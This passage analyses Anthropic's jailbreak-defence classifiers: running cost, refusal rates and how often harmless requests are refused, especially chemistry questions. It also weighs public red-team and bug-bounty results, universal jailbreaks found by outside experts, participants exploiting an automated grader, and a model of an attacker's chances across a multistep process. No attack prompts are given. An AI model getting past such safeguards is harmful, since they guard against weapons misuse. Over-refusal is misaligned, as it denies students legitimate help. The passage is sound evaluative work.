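Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to running costs. It adds so little because its first stage is a linear classifier, like the early spam filters, and uses numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while writing. This stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final decision on that traffic is based on a weighted combination of the two scores.

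The company also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper's sample of 5,000 conversations, where the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. In the newer comparison, the 2025 design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the reduction was only about a third. Two of the systems in that comparison refused less than the final version.

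A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. If ten of the million were truly dangerous, at least 98% of the refusals would be of harmless requests. Intrusion detection has the same base-rate problem, but it does less damage here because a false alarm stops one answer and need not take up an analyst's time. However, Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would be refused more often than average.

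### What red-team hours can establish

As with image classifiers, failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. If Anthropic had ended the public test after five days, it would have reported no universal jailbreak.

The results also depend on who is searching. Participants in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. By January 2026 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of the final version, but testers had spent 1,736 hours on it, less than half as many as in the public test.

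The counts of vulnerabilities are also too small to rank the designs with confidence. If the 2025 design and the final version were equally easy to break, and each attempt had the same chance of success, a result at least this favorable to the final version would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The attempts are not independent, because one person may send thousands of similar messages, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. The figures for running cost and refusals are much more reliable because they come from large amounts of ordinary traffic.

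Unreliable grading is a problem here too. A language model scored the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mainly exploited the scoring rather than bypassed the classifiers. Many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. The judge's errors probably made the classifiers look weaker than they were. In other cases a judge can miss harmful answers, so researchers cannot assume that its errors will understate a classifier's security.

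Sharma and colleagues also estimated what their results mean for someone trying to complete a long technical process. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. It assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next, which isn't true if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same jailbreak can be used at every step.

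None of these tests is a certificate, which would need a formal definition of harmful text and a limit on what the attacker may type. They cover only a few questions about weapons, asked in a chat window, and provide little evidence about other dangers or about agents that act on a user's behalf. In some respects, the public test was easier for attackers than real use would be. An automatic grader told participants which answers were good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the test. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them and, if it noticed a successful attack, retrain the classifiers.
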